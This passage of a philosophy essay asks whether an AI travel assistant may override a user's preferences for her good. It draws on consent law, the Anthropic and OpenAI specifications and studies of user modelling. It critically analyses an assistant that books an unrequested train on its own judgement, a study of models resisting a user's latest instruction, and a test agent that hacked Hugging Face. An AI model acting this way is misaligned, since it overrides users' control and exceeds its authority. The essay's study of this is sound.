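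The US Supreme Court has also ruled on a client's silence and a client's objection, in two murder cases where the lawyer conceded guilt to try to save the client from execution. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), the lawyer explained the plan to Joe Elton Nixon several times, and Nixon neither agreed nor objected. The Court held that the lawyer did not need his express consent. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), Robert McCoy insisted he was innocent and told his lawyer not to concede. The lawyer conceded anyway, and the Court ordered a new trial.

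*Nixon* gives the defender of Version B less support than it appears to. It allowed a lawyer to act on a silent client's behalf and for his benefit, but the lawyer had told Nixon the plan, whereas Nadia had never heard of the plan in her case. Unlike Nadia, the client in *McCoy* objected, but the Court's reasoning still bears on her case. The lawyer aimed to avoid a death sentence. The Court pointed out that a defendant may not share that aim, and may care more about not admitting that he killed members of his own family. A helper's aim can therefore differ from the client's even when it is as plainly good for the client as staying alive.

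### Why medicine is stricter

A patient who agrees that she wants to get better must still consent to the treatment itself. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota ear specialist had his patient's consent to operate on her right ear. When she was under anaesthetic, he found that her left ear was in a worse state and operated on that one instead. The operation was skilful and successful, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that he had committed a battery because she had not agreed to it.

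The doctor in *Mohr* pursued the goal his patient had given him. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court case, is closer to Version B. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a nine or ten per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this because, she said, serious harm was unlikely, women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, and caesareans were not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he has severe disabilities as a result. Both women had wanted a safe delivery, but the obstetrician chose the method by her own view of what was good for mothers and withheld information that might have led Montgomery to choose differently. The Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable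 alternatives.

Doctors do decide some things alone, such as which clamps and stitches to use in surgery. In an emergency, they may also treat someone who is unable to consent. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors may use professional judgement to decide which treatments are reasonable alternatives, so they need not mention every option they consider unsuitable. But the patient chooses among the reasonable treatments.

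Medicine is stricter than law or commerce about letting the professional choose the means, partly because a surgeon's choice of operation changes the patient's body, often permanently, while a lawyer's choice of precedent changes a document. The law therefore treats an unwanted operation as a wrong even if it benefits the patient. Choosing between treatments for the same illness also involves trade-offs that medical training cannot settle, such as between a longer life and the chance of having children. Lawyers face such questions less often, and when they do, as with a plea or a settlement, their professional rules similarly leave the decision to the client.

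Surgical consent rules would be unworkable for a travel assistant. Nadia would have to hear the reasonable alternatives to the train, the carriage and the seat and approve each choice, and it would be quicker to book the trip herself. A hotel booking is also less serious than an operation. Still, *Mohr* and *Montgomery* both count against the view that she can have no complaint if the assistant achieved her goal and benefited her, because the ear specialist's patient had a valid complaint even though he did both for her.

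### Means to a goal that the user never gave

All three professions suggest a limit on the delegation reply. A user who authorises an assistant to choose the means to a stated goal may not have authorised it to choose them for a further goal that the user never gave. The plumber could decide how to fix the leak, but had no authority over the landlord's diet. Nadia asked to be in Paris for the meeting, and both the flight and the train would get her there. The assistant chose between them based on how well she would sleep, which she had not mentioned.

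Stated that baldly, the limit rules out too much. Nadia had not mentioned price either, so an assistant that considered only her stated goal would have no reason to prefer a £90 ticket to a £900 one. It would end up close to literal compliance. Every sensible choice of means relies on goals that the user left out, including economy, comfort and safety. The defender can therefore ask why the assistant may consider Nadia's money but not her sleep.

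The answer depends on whether the user and the assistant both understand the goal behind a choice to be part of the task. Nadia would expect anyone booking her travel to avoid wasting her money, and she knows that the assistant expects this too, so thrift is part of what she handed over. Her sleep would be part of it only if she and the assistant had a similar understanding about that. A rough test is to imagine telling her the reason for a choice. The assistant would not need to defend "I chose this fare because it was cheaper", but if it said "I booked you out on Monday because you sleep badly", she could reasonably ask who put it in charge of her sleep.

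A better argument for Version B is that the train, by letting Nadia sleep longer, serves a goal she already has. She is presumably going to Paris to do well at the meeting, and she may do worse if she has been awake since three. But the assistant in Version B booked the train because it was better for her, without considering the meeting. If it had booked the train for the sake of the meeting, it would have a stronger claim to be acting within her purposes. Even then, it would have had to decide how much a better performance was worth in money and lost time at home, and it had predicted that she would decide this the other way.

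The assistant can still consider Nadia's welfare within this limit. Suppose two flights cost the same, land in good time and differ only in that one leaves forty minutes later. The assistant could pick the later one so that she gets more sleep, and she would have no objection because she gives up nothing she cares about. The assistant may use a goal the user never gave to break a tie, but not to justify spending her evening or her money, because deciding what those are worth was never part of its task.

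She can lift the limit by supplying the further goal herself. If she writes "Book whatever will leave me best rested, and I don't care about the cost", Version B faithfully carries out her request. But she has to know she is giving this permission. A line deep in the terms of service about "optimising your wellbeing" would not be enough, because few people who clicked past it would think they had agreed to go to Paris a day early.

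### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, lists what Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. The list includes the person's immediate desires, read "neither too literally nor too liberally", and the final goals behind them. It also includes "background desiderata", the unstated standards that a response should meet, some of which the user might not mention even if asked about her goals. For example, a programmer might want to keep the same programming language without saying so.

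Thrift in booking travel is a background desideratum in this sense. Whether sleep is one depends on Nadia, and Anthropic gives Claude reasons on both sides. Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing and not only their immediate interests. But it should also respect their right to decide matters within their own lives, care about them without being paternalistic, and avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want. Where a request is genuinely ambiguous, it should ask. Anthropic's example for autonomy is a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. That user has specified the method, so the example does not show what respect for autonomy requires when a user hasn't specified the means.

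Anthropic gives a more helpful example, in which a user asks Claude to fix one bug. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. By analogy, the assistant could mention the evening train to Nadia without booking it. But under the constitution, Claude mostly has to weigh considerations against each other, and Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. A model could weigh them badly and arrive at Version B while trying to follow the document.

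OpenAI relied more on rules in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant should consider a user's implicit goals when interpreting instructions, but never pursue goals by itself in ways that the instructions do not directly state or logically dictate. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, the assistant may suggest how to approach him but must not message him itself to make peace. This rule is close to the limit on further goals.

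The same version required a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the assistant both understood. It covered which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, what side effects were acceptable (such as spending money) and when it had to stop and check. The assistant had to keep to the agreed scope even if stepping outside it seemed best for the user, and had to ask for a wider scope if that would give a much better result. An assistant bound by this rule could not defend Version B by pointing to Nadia's sleep.

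The rule works only if the scope is agreed, and OpenAI illustrated how to agree on it with a request much like Nadia's. A user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved account. Before booking, the assistant sends a short list that includes the dates, the assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for the reservations, and asks whether to go ahead. The list turns several implied permissions into express ones in a single message. If Nadia's assistant had sent her such a list, it would have had to include "leave on Monday evening", and she could have rejected that before it booked anything.

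Under the 2025 version, the assistant should fill any remaining gaps by assuming that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, and a weak preference for things like self-actualisation and general human flourishing. OpenAI added that these assumptions must never override a user's explicit or implicit instructions. If "my travel" implied the usual flight, the assumptions could not justify the train, even if flourishing could be stretched to include sleep.

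OpenAI later updated the Model Spec on 18 August, mainly on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do (*Model Release Notes*, 2026), and revised it more extensively on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to exercise good judgement in matters their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. This applies when a user has not specified the means. OpenAI also warns in the new text that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

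The same passage rejects the appeal to a better-informed Nadia. The model may raise considerations that could change a user's mind, such as the likely regret after sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Read very strictly, this could also count against Version A, which relies on a prediction too. But OpenAI plainly does not want its models to stop at every gap. In *our approach to the model spec*, an explainer from March 2026, it expects a model carrying out a task to fill in missing details itself while keeping control of side effects. The passage makes most sense as a warning against overruling what the user wants now because of a prediction about what she will think later.

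One of the new examples involves information much like Nadia's sleep records. A user asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby for under $20, and the model has access to an old order confirmation email in which she mentioned a severe peanut allergy. According to thezvi, the good response is to find a restaurant and then ask whether she would like to include a note about the allergy. OpenAI marks it as bad to ignore the email or to place the order with the note already attached. Its reason for not attaching the note is privacy, since the model would be passing on something she told a different restaurant. The example is therefore not strictly about paternalism. But a model that adds the note is acting for the user's good on information it found in her records, and OpenAI wants it to ask first, even about a severe allergy.

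By contrast, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says that when the model helps someone compare job offers, it may rely on priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes those assumptions visible and lets her correct them. She stated that priority herself, and the model is comparing offers without accepting one. Nadia's assistant, however, spent money based on an inference from her sleep records.

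The October revision also moved the rule on side effects from the root level, where users cannot override it, to the user level, where they can do so explicitly. The change seems right in principle for delegation, though thezvi regrets it. If the limits protect the user's control over her own affairs, she should be able to loosen them, as long as she does so knowingly and without harming others.

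These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but only weak evidence of what assistants do. Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision.

At least one OpenAI product requires the user's express consent instead of leaving consent to a model's judgement. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) announce ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that lets an agent buy things for its user. Before payment, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint. With this feature, Nadia would have had to approve the Monday train before it was booked. This consent still falls short of what *Montgomery* requires, because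 the review does not include the alternatives. Nadia could approve a train without learning that the assistant had passed over her usual flight.

### Exceeding the scope without paternalism

An assistant can exceed its authority without acting paternalistically, because it may not be acting for the user's good. If Nadia's assistant also books her a trip to Paris for the following Tuesday because it has misread a calendar entry, it does something she never authorised and she may lose money, but it isn't trying to protect her. In a much more serious case, CNA notes that an autonomous agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the agent. Nobody would call that attack paternalistic, whatever the agent was authorised to do.

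It is harder to say whether an assistant can be paternalistic while staying within its authority. Suppose a woman tells her husband to pick any film he likes for the evening, and he picks a cartoon because he thinks she can't follow anything complicated. On Dworkin's analysis, her consent seems to rule out paternalism. On Quong's account, which rests on a negative judgement about a person's abilities, she still has grounds for complaint, and most people would feel insulted if they learned the reason. It is doubtful that her permission to pick any film covered picking one for that reason.

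The two faults need different safeguards. A spending cap, a list of approved websites or a deadline would catch many actions outside the scope, including the second trip to Paris if it broke the budget. They would not reliably catch Version B. If the train and the hotel together cost less than the cap, the booking passes every such check, because the fault lies in the assistant's reason for preferring it.

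## Should the assistant follow what the user would say or what would be good for the user?

Version A and Version B start from the same message and records, but they end in different tickets because the assistant ranks the journeys by a different rule in each. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks, from the user's point of view, whether an agent should do what the user intends or what is good for the user. An assistant can misjudge its user under either rule, so the answer depends partly on how well assistants can understand people.

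### Two selection rules

Let M be the open means, and let E be everything the assistant knows about the user and her situation.

- **The prediction rule** picks the method m in M with the highest value of Pr(C = m | E), where C is the method the user would choose if the assistant asked her now.
- **The benefit rule** picks the method m in M with the highest value of Σ Pr(s | E) × b(m, s). Here s runs over the ways things might turn out (Nadia sleeps badly before the flight, or she sleeps well), and b(m, s) is the assistant's estimate of how good m would be for her in each case.

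Suppose there are only two journeys, and the assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Nadia would pick the flight and a 70 per cent chance that the train is better for her. Under the prediction rule, it books the flight. The benefit rule also depends on how much better the better journey would be. If the difference is one unit either way, the train comes out ahead by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units, and the assistant books the train. But if the flight is better by three units whenever it is the better journey, because Nadia would have loved that evening at home, the train scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 units against the flight, and the assistant books the flight under both rules. The benefit rule favours the flight once the possible loss from taking the train is more than about 2.3 times the possible gain.

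The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because they concern different things. Together they imply that, in Version B, the assistant thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance both that Nadia would pick the flight and that the train would be better for her.

The prediction rule is also flawed because it is based only on which option the user is most likely to choose. Suppose a user asks the assistant to book a restaurant for dinner, and the assistant estimates a 40 per cent chance that she would choose sushi, 35 per cent Italian and 25 per cent Indian. If she isn't in the mood for sushi she will hate it, but she is always content with Italian. Under the rule the assistant would book sushi, though a sensible friend would book Italian. Nobody would call the friend paternalistic, because he is still following the user's own likes and dislikes. A better prediction rule would therefore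 include how much the user would mind each option as well as which one she would name first.

### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, ranked systems by how much they understand about what their users want. The *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, gives six levels for a powerful AI that carries out assigned tasks. Its main example is a request to cure someone's cancer.

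1. *No understanding of human intentions.* The system may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, so its users must vet every side effect themselves. Nadia would have to check that each proposed journey arrived before the meeting.
2. *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike.* The system knows in general what people care about, and so plans to seal any blood vessels it cuts. A travel assistant at this level would not propose a night on a station bench.
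3. *Do What You Know I Understood.* The system models what its users believe and reports where its own expectations differ. If Nadia thinks the early flight will get her to the meeting by nine and the assistant expects ten, it tells her.
4. *Do What I Know I Mean.* The system has a psychological model that predicts how its users behave, and it can guess that someone who asks for a cure wants the patient to be healthier. Version A belongs here.
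5. *Do What I Don't Know I Mean.* The system extrapolates a little from its model and notices when some further piece of knowledge might change the user's mind. The sleep records might do this for Nadia.
6. *Extrapolated volition.* The system does what it thinks the user would have told it to do if she were as smart as the system, for example with more knowledge and a better grasp of arguments.

A system at the fourth level is still making predictions about Nadia's actual mind, though they can be badly wrong. At the fifth level, the system moves from prediction to correction, because it describes a mind that differs from hers in some way the system has selected.

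At the fifth level, Arbital advises the system to warn the user rather than do what it thinks she would have told it to do. Nadia's assistant would write, "You slept badly before your last few early flights. Would you like the Monday train instead?" Arbital makes an exception for cases where "we trust the DWIDKIM model a lot" (the initials stand for the name of the level). The advice therefore depends on doubts about the model's accuracy, and would no longer apply if the model became good enough. Someone who accepts the paternalism objection would also want a warning, but would want it however accurate the model was.

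There is also an engineering reason for warnings. Arbital notes that a system that generates plans from such a complicated model of its users would be harder to train and more likely to break. The danger may be smaller if the model only flags problems in plans the system produced another way.

Version B may not fit any of the six levels, because even extrapolated volition refers to what Nadia would say under better conditions. An assistant that follows her deeper interests might book the train even if she would refuse it under those conditions.

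### Gabriel's targets

Gabriel does have a place for such an assistant. He lists six things that an AI system could align with, and five of them bear directly on a single user's request. (The sixth is values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do, which matters most when a request affects other people.)

| Target | What the agent follows | Nearest level of the hierarchy | The Paris booking |
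|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user says | 1 | Any journey to Paris for Tuesday's meeting |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | 2 to 4 | A sensible journey; the flight if "my travel" meant the usual |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | 4 | The flight |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | 5 and 6 | Whatever she would pick after thinking about her sleep records |
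| Interests | What is objectively best for her | None | The train, if the assistant is right |

A user's intentions often don't settle what the assistant should do. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's point that intentions are part of plans, which are typically partial, with details that people fill in later. An assistant could understand Nadia's intention perfectly and still know only that she wants to be at the meeting.

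Revealed preferences go further, but they are hard to interpret because many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Nadia might take early flights because she loves her evenings at home, because she has never looked at the train timetable, or because a former employer refused to pay for hotels. If the last explanation is right, her habit is what Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, calls adaptive, meaning that she has learned to want less because less was on offer. People also prefer things that harm them. Gabriel and colleagues report an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

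These are good reasons to doubt that Nadia's habits reflect what is good for her, but weaker reasons to reject the prediction rule. The rule can rest on her right to decide how she travels, which she has even when she chooses badly. But an assistant could still misread her behaviour. If it had seen only her past flights, it might wrongly predict another one now that somebody will pay for the hotel.

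Gabriel points out that following informed preferences would require the assistant to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences it observes. Although informed preferences look like a compromise because they still belong to the user, somebody has to decide which facts Nadia is missing and how calm and rational the imaginary Nadia should be. The correction also doesn't guarantee a prudent result, because a fully informed person can still want something that harms her.

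If the assistant aims to serve the user's interests, it needs a theory of what makes a life go well. Gabriel thinks people disagree about this less than one might fear, and notes that the most widespread accounts include health, security, relationships and autonomy. Autonomy complicates the benefit rule, because if making her own decisions is part of Nadia's good, the assistant should lower the train's score to reflect that it made this decision for her. In Version B, the assistant counted only her sleep.

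### Correcting the user by her own standards

A defender of Version B might say that the assistant corrected Nadia by her own standards and imposed nothing on her. Ben-Moshe (2023) examines this defence in *Internal and External Paternalism*. Paternalism is *internal* when the person's present judgement is mistaken by the standard of what she herself would judge under suitable conditions. That standard might come from her "true self", meaning her stable and most deeply held commitments, or from her "ideal self", meaning herself with more imagination or more coherent views. Paternalism is *external* when the standard comes from elsewhere, such as society or the paternalist.

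Ben-Moshe's main case is Mr. R., a 42-year-old rider paralysed from the neck down by a fall. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse the request, believing that Mr. R. is not himself, is an internal paternalist. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken is an external paternalist.

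Suppose Nadia had told her assistant last winter that she was sick of turning up to meetings exhausted and meant to put her sleep first. If the assistant then booked the train, it would be applying her own standard. If it relied on general advice that adults need eight hours of sleep, the standard would be external. The records in Version B show how she sleeps but not how much she cares about it, so without further evidence the correction seems to apply an external standard.

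Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to recognise the standard by thinking it over. He considers paternalism easiest to justify when the standard is her own and she could recognise it this way.

One can argue that this isn't paternalism. The philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested that soft paternalism, which interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, may not really be paternalism. Ben-Moshe argues that internal paternalism is soft in a slightly broader sense, because it also protects people from choices that are not fully their own. If both are right, an assistant that holds Nadia to her own standard is not being paternalistic. The charge that it substitutes its judgement for hers also seems to fail, because it has replaced one of her judgements with another of hers.

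Ben-Moshe himself gives the opposite answer. He thinks internal paternalism is still paternalism because it limits a person's liberty or interferes with her decision, even when doing so promotes her autonomy. He also considers a patient who resents unwanted treatment and does not care that some truer version of himself would have wanted it. Such a patient might have no reason to mind this less than being subjected to a stranger's values. Ben-Moshe replies that the treatment is easier to justify if the patient could come to accept the standard behind it by deliberating.

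For Nadia, the second answer is more convincing. Her sleep and her evenings at home may both matter by her own standards, and an assistant that books the train has chosen between them for her. Ben-Moshe warns that a paternalist can easily project his own values onto someone's "true self". He would have doctors act as internal paternalists only if they are wary of this and if they (or a relative, say) know the patient well and deliberate with him at length before or after acting, whereas Nadia's assistant had no such conversation with her.

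Ben-Moshe's reply also weakens the defender's case. He observes that paternalism would hardly be needed if Mr. R. could reach the right conclusion immediately. Mr. R. may be too shaken to think clearly for weeks, but Nadia could read a two-line message about her sleep and decide within minutes. The more likely she is to agree after thinking about it, the less reason the assistant has to book the train without telling her.

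### How well do language models read their users?

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer a person's motives as well as her habits from screenshots of her computer use over several days. A language model turns the screenshots into factual observations, then groups these into "insights" about why she acts as she does, first within each day and then across days.

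Nine participants rated 174 statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. Some were insights, which a model had inferred about their motives, and the rest were plainer statements from an earlier system. The insights averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, compared with −0.37 for the plainer statements. For accuracy, the insights averaged 1.30 and the plainer statements 1.72, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants therefore mildly agreed with the insights overall. But people often accept a thoughtful description of themselves that would fit almost anyone, and the study did not compare these ratings with participants' ratings of insights about someone else.

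In a second study, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an agent proposed for 35 of their tasks. Half of the proposals drew on the insights, and the other half used only the context of the task. On a seven-point scale, the insight-based proposals scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, against 3.84 for the others, and both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For a report on AI and social media, the ordinary agent offered an outline. The insight-based agent had inferred that the user turned to social media when work felt uncertain, so it offered to split the job into small tasks with scheduled breaks. She might welcome this as a suggestion, but if she had only asked for help with the report and the agent had scheduled her afternoon, she could complain much as Nadia does. The participants rated proposals, so their ratings support offering such help more than imposing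 it.

The system also made mistakes. It observed one student only during spring break, and its conclusions did not match how she saw herself. Another participant read that cooking with friends conflicted harmfully with his research, and he began to wonder whether his life was in disarray. He agreed that the two competed for his time but denied that this was a problem. The model had described his behaviour correctly but misjudged what was good for him, and an assistant that follows the benefit rule can make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues connect this error with the risk of paternalism and suggest letting users edit what the agent proposes.

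Predicting what a user would choose can also be hard. Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), in *Rushes*, recorded 44,226 decisions by 8,167 players of story games, who usually chose among four ways to continue the plot. Given the story, the options and the player's earlier choices, GPT-5 predicted 34.2 per cent of later choices correctly. Always predicting the most popular option was right 36.4 per cent of the time, and a standard recommendation method that compares players with one another did best, at 37.7 per cent. Random guessing among four options would be right 25 per cent of the time. The players' histories were short, and a whim in a game is probably harder to predict than a routine choice such as a weekly commute. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Even so, an assistant that claims to know what a particular user would pick may predict no better than one that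 knows only what most people pick.

Majority preferences can be a poor guide to what one person prefers. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares individual users' rankings of language models with the overall ranking. By one method, the average correlation was only 0.04, and 57 per cent of users had a correlation near or below zero. Another method gave an average of 0.43, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both figures are low enough that an individual's ranking can differ substantially from the overall one.

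An assistant's picture of the user can also go out of date. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies assistants that let this picture override the user's latest instruction. The case is related but different, because the user had stated what she wanted. Six models each spent ten rounds discussing a dismissed employee with a simulated executive, who then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the discussion. The models produced a usable letter in 197 of 270 runs. When five of them received the same requests without any history, they complied all 130 times. So the earlier conversation made some of them resist a task they could do.

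Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people and an assistant whose replies were scripted. Participants first wrote a letter backing a start-up, then decided to withdraw their investment and asked for a cancellation letter. Sixty received a letter that suspended the investment instead, with no sign that it differed from their request, and 45 sent it. Afterwards, 34 of those 45 said they wanted suspension, while 11 still wanted to cancel. Some would have changed their minds anyway, since 43 per cent of those who received the right letter did so, compared with 70 per cent of those who received the wrong one. Yang concludes that assistants should treat what they have learned about a user as provisional and give priority to her present instruction.

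### What error does to the benefit rule

The assistant can check a prediction of what Nadia would choose by asking her or by seeing what she books for herself, but it has no comparable way to check an estimate of what is good for her. Her silence after a train journey might mean that she was glad of the sleep, or that she didn't bother to complain. Yang's experiment suggests that some people come to want what the assistant gave them, so an assistant that learned from their acceptance could become more confident without being right. If it books the train every time, it also never sees what she would have done.

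The 70 per cent may also be too high from the start. Suppose it comes from the sleep records alone, and Nadia picks the journey that is better for her three times in four. If the assistant then learns that she would pick the flight, it should lower the chance that the train is better from 70 per cent to about 44. If the stakes are equal, the assistant would now book the flight under the benefit rule as well. In this simple model, her choice outweighs the records whenever she is right more than 70 per cent of the time, because it is then a better guide to her own good than they are. She may well be right that often, because she knows what the evening at home is worth to her, which the records do not show.

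The argument from error has limits, however, because Nadia makes mistakes too. People underestimate how tired they will be, and an assistant with two years of records might predict her tiredness better than she can. If it could also show that it judged the whole trade-off better than she did, including the evening, the argument from error would favour the benefit rule.

### Would a perfect model remove the objection?

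Suppose the assistant knew for certain what Nadia would pick, what was good for her, and what she would say if she saw all the evidence. Some people value a person's say over her own life only because she usually knows best what is good for her. They would then have no reason to object to the assistant booking the train.

For anyone who thinks the decision is Nadia's by right, perfect accuracy changes Version A much more than Version B. In Version A, she would always get the journey she would have chosen. Like the owner of the borrowed car, she could still say that someone should have asked, but few people would insist on being asked about a flight they take every week. In Version B, the assistant would be certain both that the train was better for her and that she would pick the flight.

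The assistant would also know how she would respond to a warning. If seeing her sleep records would change her mind, a short message would lead her to choose the same train herself. If it would not, booking the train overrides a choice she would still make knowing all the facts. In either case, the assistant's accuracy is not a reason to book the train without telling her. It would need some other reason, such as the disruption a message would cause or that nobody could reach her before the fare expired.

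## Do hard and soft paternalism give different verdicts?

Hard and soft paternalists agree that if a warning would change Nadia's mind, her assistant can simply warn her. They disagree about what the assistant may do once she has understood the warning and still wants the flight.

### The damaged bridge

Both views go back to an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks the officer may grab him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because being free means doing what you want, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

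This permission applies only when it is certain that the bridge is unsafe. If crossing is merely risky, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The officer may then warn him but not hold him back, unless the person crossing is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

In Gerald Dworkin's version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man speaks only Japanese, so the officer cannot warn him. A soft paternalist would hold the man long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he does know, and wants to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

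Joel Feinberg, who developed soft paternalism in the most detail, asked more broadly whether a person's choice is voluntary enough. He held that others may interfere with conduct that harms only the person herself if it is not substantially voluntary, or for as long as they need to find out whether it is. Ignorance, pressure from other people, and passing states such as exhaustion can all make a choice less voluntary. The standard rises with the stakes, so giving away a house must be more voluntary than ordering a very hot curry. Feinberg was writing about criminal law and, as Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), accepted that preventing self-harm that is less than substantially voluntary is always a good reason for a prohibition.

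Other authors use these words differently. In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope uses "weak" to mean soft and "strong" to mean hard, whereas Dworkin gives weak and strong paternalism a separate meaning. Writers on nudging often call a measure soft because the pressure is mild, as with a reminder or a default that people can change. An assistant that kept gently pushing a fully informed Nadia towards the train would be a soft paternalist in that sense but a hard one in Feinberg's.

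### Nadia and the strike

Suppose airport staff have called a strike for Tuesday, and the airline has announced that it may cancel some morning flights. Nadia asks for travel to Paris. She would pick the early flight if asked now, but only because she hasn't heard about the strike. An assistant that follows soft paternalism tells her about the strike, asks whether she still wants the flight, and books whatever she says. Soft paternalism therefore gives the assistant a reason to interrupt even Version A.

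The assistant should not book the train without checking with Nadia first, because the strike is only a danger, and she may think the risk worth taking. If the airline had already cancelled the flight, the assistant could rule it out without paternalism, since the flight could no longer get her to the meeting. If the assistant could not reach her before the last train seats sold out, her position would be more like that of the man on the bridge, and the assistant could reasonably hold a seat until she replied.

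Now suppose Nadia has read about the strike. She thinks her flight will probably leave, and plans to join the meeting by video if it doesn't. A soft paternalist would book the flight. If the assistant doesn't know whether she has seen the news, it can find out with one short message. It should not ask again at lunchtime and in the evening, because that would wear her down without revealing anything new.

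Version B fails the soft paternalist's test whether or not Nadia knows that she sleeps badly before early flights. If she has never noticed, the assistant should have told her, and if she has, it should have booked the flight. Pausing is also much easier for the assistant, which only has to wait before buying a ticket, than for Mill's officer, who has to seize a man already walking towards the bridge.

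Even a pause can be unwelcome. Feinberg would not force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but he would allow a rule that they take a safety course and then decide for themselves. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Jason Hanna's work reports his objection that this position is unstable. He argues that if the course is justified because it serves riders' interests despite their wishes, there is nothing especially wrong with paternalism. If that reason does not justify it, the course is itself hard paternalism, because it restricts riders' freedom to decide how to make the choice.

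The same objection applies to an assistant that insists on telling Nadia about her sleep after she has asked it to stop. She can avoid the problem if she can turn these warnings off, which a rider cannot do with a compulsory course. The assistant could reasonably read such a request narrowly, though, and still tell her about strikes, since she objected only to hearing about her sleep.

An assistant could also be too quick to decide that a choice is not voluntary. Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are actually hard paternalism, and asks people who favour such restrictions to say so openly. An assistant could stretch it in the same way by assuming that anyone who prefers an evening at home to a good night's sleep must be tired or short-sighted. If it treats Nadia's preference itself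 as proof of such a defect, it will never count her choice as voluntary enough, however much information she has.

### The case for overruling her

Hard paternalists think that information often isn't enough. In a 2012 book defending coercive paternalism, the philosopher Sarah Conly draws on psychological research to argue that people predictably choose means that defeat their own goals. Smokers, for example, keep smoking after reading the warning on the packet. Conly would have the law forbid some of these choices when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. She denies that this is disrespectful, because it treats people according to their actual ability to reason.

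The best case for Version B along these lines would need a different story, in which the assistant has warned Nadia before each of her last ten trips. Each time she agreed that the train was more sensible, took the flight anyway because she couldn't face packing on Monday, and told a colleague on Tuesday afternoon that she would never do it again. An eleventh warning would probably achieve nothing. By her own account the flight is a mistake, and the assistant could prevent it for the price of a hotel room.

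Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, offers a stricter test. He argues that hard paternalism is justified if and only if it meets seven conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold.
2. The aim is to protect the person from significant harm.
3. The conduct matters little to her autonomy, or it matters a great deal but her reasons for it are irrational.
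4. No morally preferable and less restrictive alternative, such as soft paternalism, is available.
5. The interference is very likely to work.
6. It prevents more harm than it causes.
7. It restricts her no more than necessary.

The original Version B fails the second condition. Pope thinks that preventing harm can justify overruling someone but that providing a benefit cannot, so he accepts seatbelt laws and rejects compulsory press-ups. One bad night is arguably a harm, but not a significant one. Similarly, in Pope's own example of a dilapidated bridge, nobody may stop a person from crossing if the worst that can happen is that she gets wet. Version B also fails the fourth condition, because the assistant could have sent a message. It is also unclear that the plan would work, since many people sleep badly in hotels.

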